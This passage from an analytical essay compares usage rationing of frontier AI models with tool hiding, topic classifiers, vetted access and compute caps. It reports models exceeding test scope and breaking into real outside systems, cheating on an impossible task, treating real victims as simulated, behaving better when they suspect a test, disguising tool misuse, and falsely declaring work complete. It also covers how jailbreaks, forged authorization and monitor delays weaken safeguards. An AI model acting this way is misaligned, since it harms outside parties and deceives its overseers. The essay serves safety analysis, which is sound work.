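| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those needed next, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those needed next, with risky ones hidden until authorization | 0.18 | 0% |

The 26 risky tools include medium-risk ones, but the study's severity score implies 23 were high-risk. The program completed every legitimate task under all five methods. Iyer and Babu then compared the last two methods using seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. With every model, attacks again succeeded 25 percent of the time under the fourth method and 0 percent under the fifth.

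The zero is nearly guaranteed by the design, since an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have. The 25 percent also reflects the design, because 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. It is more useful to know that hiding tools didn't prevent any legitimate work and used only about 17 percent more tokens than the method that ignored risk. But when the penalty for risk was set too low, the system failed half of the tasks that needed a risky tool.

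The protection also depends on where the authorization comes from. When Iyer and Babu let the hidden instructions forge it, the attack success rate returned to 25 percent. The system can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it has been properly authorized to use, and they have yet to test it on attacks that other people designed.

Still, rationing would do much worse against this kind of attack. Summarizing an e-mail takes three steps in the simulated office: finding it, reading it and writing the summary. An instruction hidden in the e-mail can take effect as soon as the agent reads it, so a step limit strict enough to stop the attack would also stop the summary.

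### Blocking topics

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that classifiers check requests to Fable for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

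That average is a poor guide to how much the block affects any one person. Most users would never notice it, but a biologist would lose the strong model for most professional questions, because Anthropic made the biology and chemistry block broad so that it could release Fable sooner.

Jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, can get past topic blocks. Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely. OpenAI also trains its models themselves to refuse. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

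### How the restrictions compare with rationing

The table assumes that the company runs the model on computers it owns or rents. "Time to lift" is how long the company would take to end the limit after deciding to.

| | What it removes | How it leaks | Cost to honest users | Time to lift | How an outsider could check | Does it survive theft of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing | Some runs, or the later part of long runs | One short run may be enough; users can open more accounts | Less work on every subject | Minutes | Audit computing records | No |
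| Pausing training | Abilities the model would have gained | Rivals continue; older models keep running | A later start for every new use | Days or weeks, and the delay remains | Inspect the training computers | Yes, for abilities that no model has yet gained |
| Withholding release | All use by customers | Staff still run the model; insiders may share it | The whole model | Days, if safeguards are ready | See whether it is on sale, though internal use stays hidden | No |
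| Vetted access | Use by people without approval | Contractors and shared accounts | The whole model for some, paperwork for others | Minutes to open access to everyone | Audit the list of users and their logins | No |
| Removing tools or internet | Actions that need those tools | Configuration mistakes; unexpected uses of other tools | Jobs that need the tools or live information | Minutes | Test the agent's working environment | No, because a thief can add tools |
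| Blocking topics | Help in the chosen areas | Jailbreaks; dangerous topics missing from the list | Legitimate work in those areas | Minutes for a filter, longer for trained refusals | Send test requests | Not for filters; partly for trained refusals |

Nearly all these measures are seriously vulnerable to theft. Fable's classifiers are separate from the model, so a thief who copied Fable would get the equivalent of Mythos without any safeguards. A ration would also no longer apply, and only the thief's supply of chips would limit the number of runs. Restrictions therefore need good security. In August, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for its most capable models' weights, the parameters that a thief would need to copy.

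The table also gives rationing one clear advantage over vetting and topic blocks, which is that honest users keep some access to everything.

### What restrictions miss

Defenders of rationing can argue that restricting capability also prevents useful work. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In biology, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was better than specialized models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Blocking the topic would take this ability away from gene therapists as well as terrorists, while rationing would let the therapists use it for their most important questions.

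Restricting capability also requires guessing in advance where the danger lies, which a limit on runs does not. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos for the virus task. The company used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but by June it was no longer certain that this was enough. Before October, few people would have listed a link-shortening service as a dangerous tool. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk labels, which judge each tool separately, miss tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

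Some dangerous work does take a long time. Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours to develop a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attack was a major research advance but didn't affect any system in use. A limit of a few hours per run would have given people many chances to review the work. The 31-minute exploit, by contrast, began with a flaw that was already public. Finding new weaknesses may generally take longer than exploiting known ones, though two examples aren't enough to establish that.

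The best argument for rationing may be that companies have to switch off their own restrictions to test a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's summer incidents involved models that were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Rules about customers don't cover these tests, but a limit on their number and length could.

### Using both

Restricting capability and rationing runs have effects that multiply. If a restriction makes harm ten times less likely in each run and a ration cuts the number of runs tenfold, the expected number of harmful runs falls a hundredfold. This assumes the remaining runs are no more dangerous than those the ration removed, which would be false if attackers used their full allowance while everyone else cut back.

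Limits on repeated attempts would make topic blocks stronger. Suppose each jailbreak attempt independently has an 8.5 percent chance of working, the share of requests that Astra failed to refuse in OpenAI's tests. An attacker would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success in 25 attempts, but only 23 percent in three. Real attackers learn from failure, so their odds would rise faster. The limit should apply to suspicious requests, so that it doesn't affect most honest users. Anthropic already aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

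Vetted accounts could also have limits. A cap on each account wouldn't have kept the forum group out of Mythos Preview, but it could have reduced what they were able to do with it over those two weeks.

Rationing also reduces the computation needed for monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computation it monitors, so halving the monitored runs would roughly halve the extra computation. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. Mythos wrote its Windows exploit in about 30 minutes, half the time this process allows. Automatic blocks can act sooner, but where stopping a model depends on people, a company could end each run after 20 minutes and start the next only after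 the monitoring system had cleared the last.

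## The dispute over rare use

A company that rations its strongest model will usually save it for work that a cheaper model can't do. People disagree about whether this reduces the risk or concentrates it in the runs that remain. Some argue that fewer runs mean fewer chances for harm, and that people can check each run far more carefully. Others argue that the remaining runs are the hardest and most consequential, that people may trust the model more on them, and that the company has less experience to learn from about how the model fails.

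These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a rationed model can be more dangerous per run but do less harm in total. Concentration is an argument against rationing only if rare use makes the remaining runs more dangerous than they would otherwise be.

### An example with 10,000 tasks

Suppose a company gives its strong model 10,000 tasks a month, of which 500 are hard. The chance of harm is 1 in 100,000 on an ordinary task and 1 in 1,000 on a hard one. The company has 1,000 hours of human review available each month.

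| | All tasks | Hard tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a month | 10,000 | 500 |
| Expected harmful events, ordinary tasks | 0.095 | 0 |
| Expected harmful events, hard tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected harmful events, total | 0.595 | 0.5 |
| Average chance of harm per run | 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Review time per run | 6 minutes | 2 hours |

Keeping only the hard tasks cuts use by 95 percent but expected harm by only 16 percent. Under the exposure formula, expected harm would also fall by 95 percent if every run were equally dangerous, or if the company picked its 500 tasks at random. Dropping the 500 hard tasks instead would cut use by 5 percent and expected harm by 84 percent, but the company would lose the work it most wanted the model for. A hard task carries 100 times the risk of an ordinary one, so it provides more value for the same risk only if it is worth more than 100 times as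 much.

The result depends heavily on how much more dangerous the hard tasks are:

| Danger of a hard task, relative to an ordinary one | Cut in expected harm from keeping only hard tasks |
|---|---|
| The same | 95% |
| 10 times | 66% |
| 19 times | 50% |
| 100 times | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 2% |

These figures count harmful events regardless of their size. If an accident on a hard task also does ten times as much damage, the ration in the original example removes only 2 percent of the expected damage.

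The benefit of rationing would also disappear if rare use raised the chance of harm on each hard task by just 19 percent, from 1 in 1,000 to 1.19 in 1,000, because the company would again expect 0.595 harmful events a month. Misplaced trust or lack of experience could plausibly cause such an increase. There would be no benefit either if the other 9,500 tasks went to a weaker model that was just as likely to cause harm on them.

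Better review could outweigh all of this. Suppose reviewers catch 10 percent of harmful events in time if they have six minutes per run, and 80 percent if they have two hours. Expected harm is then 0.54 events a month if the model runs all the tasks and 0.1 if it runs only the hard ones, a reduction of 81 percent. If reviewers with two hours catch only 20 percent, the reduction is 25 percent.

However, the company could get most of that benefit without rationing. It could keep all 10,000 tasks, leave the ordinary ones unreviewed, and spend the full 1,000 hours reviewing the hard ones. Expected harm would be about 0.2 events a month, so nearly four fifths of the improvement comes from focusing review on the hard tasks. The rest comes from rationing, which removes the ordinary tasks. Both plans require the company to know which tasks are hard.

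### Whether hard tasks are more dangerous

The chance of harm varies enormously between tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), with effects on real people and organizations. Three tasks with that level of risk would add more expected harm to the company's month than all 10,000 others. However, the model had internet access and was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

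Anthropic's search of its own records also found that the danger was concentrated in a small part of the work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found only four cases in which a model had broken into a real outside system, or one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, found three of the four cases, or one per 47,000. Break-ins were therefore roughly 50 times as frequent in the cybersecurity tests as in the flagged transcripts overall, although four cases are too few for a precise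 ratio.

In both cases the danger depended on the subject and the working conditions rather than on the difficulty of the task. A very hard mathematical proof may be harmless, while a routine change to a hospital's records could hurt someone. A company that saved its strong model for the hardest tasks might use it mostly for proofs, and limiting its use this way would then reduce harm by much more than 16 percent.

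Difficulty itself may still add some danger, because a model that can't succeed legitimately has more reason to cheat. UK AISI once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. The attempt did no damage, and it is only one case.

### Trust and attention

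Research on factory automation gives some support to the concentration argument. Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators' skills deteriorate when they don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may be a beginner again when it fails. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's point that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder for the person who still has to do them. Rationing could similarly weaken the skills of people who check a model's work. Someone who checks the strong model's work twice a month, always on a problem at the edge of their own knowledge, gets little practice at spotting its mistakes.

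Frequent use can also make users less attentive. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users who see many such requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. If the model ran less often, users would see fewer requests and might think more about each one.

People also seem to grant the model more freedom as they get used to it. New users let Claude Code work without approval for each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40 percent, according to a summary of Anthropic's research reposted by CFA UK, a professional body for investors. Experienced users also interrupted the agent slightly more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If rare users behave like new ones, they will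 be more cautious, which is the opposite of what the concentration argument assumes. But these figures concern everyday programming, and don't show how people treat a model they consult only when everyone else is stuck and whose answer they may be unable to check.

### What a clean record shows

A company that has seen no failures in n runs of its model can use the rule of three to estimate a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n.

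The rule follows from the exposure formula, in which the probability that n independent runs all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above about 3 percent.

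In the example, a month without harm gives these bounds:

| | Clean runs | Upper bound on the average chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Hard tasks only | 500 | 6 in 1,000 |

The ration makes the bound on the rate of harmful events 20 times looser. A month without a harmful event is weak evidence with or without the ration, since the company has a 55 percent chance of such a month when the model does all the tasks and a 61 percent chance when it does only the hard ones. The company would need 3,000 hard tasks without a harmful event, or six months' work, to bring the bound for hard tasks down to 1 in 1,000. If the true rate for hard tasks is 1 in 1,000, a harmful event will probably occur before then.

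But the twentyfold gap exaggerates what the company loses. It does 500 hard tasks a month either way, so the bound on the failure rate for those tasks stays at 6 in 1,000. The 9,500 ordinary runs tighten only the bound on the average failure rate. They are evidence about hard tasks only if the model fails in similar ways on both, for example if it starts ignoring access restrictions in small jobs first.

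The rule can also mislead a company that uses it to choose between two plans. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these bounds makes the result more pessimistic. In the example, the bound for 10,000 clean runs allows 3 harmful events a month. If the company calculates separate bounds for the ordinary and hard tasks, each bound allows 3 events and the total becomes 6, although the record is the same.

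*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything already known about a risk, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose earlier models caused one harmful event in 1,000 similar tasks, and the company gives this history the same weight as 1,000 runs of the new model. After 500 runs without harm, its estimate would be one in 1,500, about a ninth of the rule-of-three bound. This helps a company that uses its model rarely, as long as the new model fails much as the old ones did.

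### Confining costly safety to a few decisions

Some people who favor special treatment for critical tasks argue that companies could afford expensive safety measures by using them only where a mistake would be catastrophic. A company that pays for them on every action will usually lose customers to one that doesn't. But if it spends 100 times as much as usual on one action in 1,000, its total costs rise by only about 10 percent.

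The extra money could pay for several independent monitors, or for a model its developers have vetted more thoroughly. The company could also redesign the work so that only one small step is dangerous, just as banks let only a few employees move money directly. For example, an ordinary agent might prepare a change to a customer database, but only a closely checked run could apply it.

The total cost depends on how rare the critical decisions are. In the example, 5 percent of tasks are hard, and spending 100 times as much on all of them would make the total bill nearly six times as large. To hold the increase to 10 percent, the company could spend that much on only about ten tasks a month, and it would have to identify the ten that matter most.

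Mistakes in that choice are not necessarily ruinous. Suppose the company keeps all 10,000 tasks and gives the hard ones two hours of review, which catches 80 percent of harmful events, but it overlooks one hard task in ten. The expected number of harmful events rises from 0.195 to 0.235 a month, about a fifth. But the overlooked tasks may be the worst ones, because nobody foresaw danger in them.

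This argument supports concentrated checking more than it supports rare use. A company can limit its most expensive precautions to a few decisions while the model continues its other work. The company needs to ration the model's use only if ordinary tasks are too dangerous for light checking, or if nobody can tell which tasks are ordinary.

### Learning from wide use

Critics of rare use argue that people discover how a model fails mainly by using it widely and watching closely. Similarly, On Biostatistics (2008) explains that clinical trials are large enough to show whether a drug works but too small to reveal rare side effects, which only reliable monitoring after the drug goes on sale will find.

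OpenAI uses records of wide use to test the safety of new models before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes real conversations with an older model, removes that model's last reply, and has a new model write its own. Another model then grades the new replies for misbehavior, which produces a forecast that the company can compare with what happens after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

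The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the forecasts also correctly predicted whether misbehavior would become more or less common for 12 of the 13 kinds whose frequency changed substantially. OpenAI's usual test, made of difficult prompts, was right for 7. The method would also have caught a new form of cheating before release, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search.

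Some forecasts were badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of that same cheating per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the method was no better overall than assuming the new model would behave like the last one, though it was useful mainly where behavior had changed.

The method also misses rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Wide use alone therefore can't show that a model won't cause a catastrophe, and a company that waited for one to appear in its records would find out too late to prevent it.

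The method weakens the case for wide use in another way, because the conversations come from an older model. A company could let people use a weak model freely, then replay the records with a strong model to see how it would have behaved. The company would gain some experience of the strong model without giving that model any real power. OpenAI did something close to this for agents. It used 120,000 sessions between its employees and GPT-5.4 to preview GPT-5.5, with another model imitating the tools so that GPT-5.5 couldn't damage real systems.

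Replays are an incomplete substitute for real use because people ask a stronger model for different things. They would also save a rationed model for their hardest work, which may be rare in the weak model's records. The company in the example could get 10,000 runs by replaying each of its 500 hard tasks 20 times, but repeating a task reveals less than trying a new one.

### Tests that the model recognizes

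If rare use leaves people with less experience of a model, the natural remedy is to test it more. This works only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere, and the latest models often suspect that they are being tested.

UK AISI published evidence of this in December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated, or that considering the possibility changed its behavior.

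If a model sometimes suspects that it is being tested, good test results could be much weaker evidence that it rarely fails. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing in only 400 of 10,000 test runs without a failure, only those 400 would count as evidence. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be 75 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

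One experiment found an effect in that direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

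In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results a lot, improving them if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was not.

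A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated can also become an excuse for causing harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

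Tests may make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and a company can't simply correct for the error. This strengthens the case for learning from real use. Replayed conversations may avoid this problem. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and almost all traditional tests. But GPT-5.2 is now an old model, and newer ones may be better at recognizing replayed conversations as tests.

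### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would be how dangerous hard tasks are relative to ordinary ones. A company could have people rate each task's difficulty and possible consequences before the model starts, then count the failures in each group. Harmful events are too rare to count, since the company in the example would need about five years to see 30 of them on hard tasks. Near misses, such as forbidden actions that a safeguard blocked, would accumulate faster. If they were 100 times as common as harmful events, hard tasks would produce about 50 a month. The company could also use these records to check whether failures on ordinary tasks predict failures on hard ones, and so how much useful experience it would lose by rationing the model.

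The value of longer review is easier to measure. Researchers could plant known faults in finished work, give some reviewers six minutes and others two hours, and compare how many faults each group catches. If the two-hour group catches hardly any more, the dilution argument is much weaker.

A similar experiment could test the effect on trust by randomly assigning people to use the strong model either every day or only for occasional hard problems, then comparing how many of its mistakes each group accepts on the same hard tasks. In the example, if harm rises in proportion to the mistakes people accept, a 19 percent increase in accepted mistakes among the occasional users would cancel the benefit of the ration, leaving aside any gain from longer review.

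Companies would also have to report how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, but that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the choices changed or in which direction. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track the gap between how models behave in tests and in real work. If that gap proves small and stable for the strongest models, tests could replace much of the experience lost by using them rarely.

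## How much ability a compute budget takes away

A per-run cap prevents harm only if the harmful work takes more computation than the cap allows, and breaking into a company's network can take tens of millions of tokens. UK AISI's tests of models at different budgets suggest that a tight cap removes a lot of ability on long tasks and almost none on some short ones, and that newer models make up the loss within about a year.

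### What a budget counts

The simplest budget counts every token the model reads or writes. Reading usually takes up most of the budget, because an agent rereads the record of its work at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to that record, a run of 100 steps reads about 10 million tokens in total, and a run of 200 steps reads about 40 million. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the tokens used, unless the agent replaces older parts of the record with a summary.

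Rereading text takes less compute than reading new text, because the provider can store its earlier calculations, and some budgets account for this. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each run 10 hours and 5 million tokens, but counted an output token as two new input tokens and a stored token as a tenth of one. If a new input token counts as one, an agent could use the whole budget by reading 1 million new tokens, rereading 20 million stored ones and writing 1 million. That is 22 million tokens, over four times what the budget would allow if all tokens counted equally, as UK AISI counts them.

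A budget can also count hours. But as *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) points out, hours include delays from slow tools, and several agents working at once can use more computation than one agent in the same time.

### Warnings, hard stops and overruns

Some budgets are only advisory. They show the agent or its user how much is left, but the agent may continue past the limit. It may also stop far too early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents could check their remaining tokens, computing power and time at any point. Both used less than half of their allowance for model calls. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.

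Hard stops differ in how strictly they enforce a budget. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested several on an agent stuck retrying, with a cap of about half a cent. Limits on the number of steps let spending reach as much as 14 times the cap, because steps vary in cost. Programs that added up the cost after each call allowed one call too many. Khan's own program set aside the most that the next call could cost, refused the call if the budget couldn't cover it, and never exceeded the cap. But its default estimates were four to six times the actual cost, so it could end a run that still had money left. Khan also doesn't extend the guarantee of staying under the cap to reasoning models, because a provider may bill for more hidden scratch work than the program set aside.

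Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from 2023 to 2026, using public bug reports on 21 software projects for building agents. One user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a fault in how it summarized long sessions. The catalogue also has 47 related entries, such as requests for missing budget features, for a total of 110. The largest group, with 27 entries, involved repeated retries, and a group of 12 involved software with no proper overall budget. These groups are rough, since two people sorting the entries agreed only moderately on the causes. Because Khan searched specifically for overspending, the catalogue shows that it recurs but not how common it is. Khan found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before a user paid for it, but a catalogue of overruns would be unlikely to include such a case.

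An agent that gives parts of its task to sub-agents has to divide its budget among them. Otherwise, each sub-agent may check the balance before the others have spent anything. If five sub-agents each see a balance of $10 and spend $9, they spend $45 in total. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions that tracked the balance correctly never overspent in 30 runs each.

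Agent software also handles unfinished work poorly. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's agent kit on what happens when a run reaches its step limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now." A sudden stop could do damage if the agent was partway through changing a database.

A cap meant for safety has to hold even when the user wants to exceed it, whereas a company that sets a cap to save money can tolerate an occasional overrun. Khan notes that customers can bypass limits in their own software but not limits enforced on the provider's servers, so a safety cap should be enforced on those servers.

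### Choosing a budget for a target error rate

A company can set a budget by deciding how many mistakes it will accept. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for reasoning models. While the model works on a problem, the method repeatedly checks how confident the model would be if it had to answer immediately. The method stops the model when this confidence reaches an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises over time, so the method stops a model whose confidence grows too slowly.

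Either kind of stop can be a mistake. The model may be confident in a wrong answer, or the method may abandon a problem that the model was about to solve. The researchers set the thresholds using problems with known answers. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 5 percent. The method tries many thresholds and discards those whose estimated error rate is too high, after adjusting for the limited number of problems. It then picks the remaining thresholds that waste the fewest steps, counting steps taken after the model has found the right answer and those spent on problems it never solves.

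The resulting limit on errors holds with high probability, provided that new problems resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. The method is a good way to shorten runs without losing much ability, because it cuts the steps that contribute least. But it would do little to prevent a capable model from completing a dangerous task, because it would not stop an attacker's run that was making steady progress.

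Agents need a different approach because their tasks vary so much in length. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes how to calculate, before a task starts, an upper bound on how long it should take. The method learns from earlier runs, including those that hit a time limit before finishing. A company could send runs that exceed their bounds to a reviewer, which would catch more odd behavior than one fixed cap for every task.

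### What larger budgets add

The strongest evidence that caps reduce dangerous ability comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. This required no extra skill from the person running the attack.

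Newer models also did much more with the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6. The best run at any budget completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview later finished all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts. No model the institute tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have prevented every complete attack in these tests.

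The effect was smaller on shorter hacking tasks. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so cutting a cap from 50 million to 25 million tokens would lower the success rate roughly as much as cutting it from 2 million to 1 million. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

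McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked beyond hacking. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five sets of tasks, in programming, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. Each model tried every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct. The researchers compared performance at the largest budget that other evaluators typically use with performance at a larger one:

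| Test | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 tokens | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

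All six models reached a plateau on the medical conversations within 16,000 tokens. Programming looks similar in the table only because its typical budgets are already large. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming tests by about 25 percent. A cap of 1 million tokens would therefore take away a good deal of programming ability, while a cap of 16 million would take away hardly any.

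The institute suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit. If so, a cap would weaken hacking much more than harmful advice, though the institute didn't test harmful advice directly. The academic questions are a partial exception, since models gained on them without any tools. But the models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't.

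### Human time and tokens

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. UK AISI estimates that, at an 80 percent success rate, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the same increase raised the horizon from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

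The institute also compared the time people take on a task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, it found a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a factor multiplies the other by a fixed power of that factor. It reports an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0 but doesn't give the equation, so it is unclear which quantity is raised to that power. If human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7, cutting the token cap tenfold makes the longest feasible task 5 times shorter. If tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7, the same cut makes it 27 times shorter.

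The institute's own examples better fit the first version, in which human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7. The institute says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. If the one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, then under the first version the one-hour task takes about 350 times as many, or 1.7 million. If tokens instead grew as human time to a power of 1.0 or less, the one-hour task would take at most 60 times as many, or 300,000. The time horizons also fit the first version, because they became 7 times as long with 20 times as many tokens, which implies an exponent of 0.65. With that exponent, halving the length of task a model can finish requires cutting its token budget by almost two thirds.

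The relationship may differ in other fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens models used per correct answer on mathematical puzzles with the time the five fastest people took. Tokens rose more slowly than human time, so ten times the budget would cover puzzles that take people more than ten times as long. But the analysis left out puzzles that a model solved less than half the time.

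Even for hacking, the time a task takes a human only loosely predicts whether a cap would prevent it. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks, each estimated to take a human more than eight hours, on every attempt and within 2.5 million tokens. A cap at that level would have blocked none of them. The longest task in the suite is 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is slightly longer than any task the institute tested.

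### Plateaus and retries

A generous cap takes away very little ability if performance levels off as a model keeps running. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found such plateaus among models from every period studied. The paper was a fellowship project with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It examined whether developers could evade such a ban by training a smaller model and running it for longer.

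More inference compute can make up for less training compute, up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to perform equally well. In the example given, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens on a set of hard science questions to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that used 111,300, which is a factor of only 14. Both factors fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100, and the evidence probably doesn't support a more precise one.

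The trade should also work in reverse. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, a cap that cut inference compute tenfold would reduce a model's ability about as much as a fivefold cut in training compute. A company could make up the loss by training a larger model, unless a government limited training as well.

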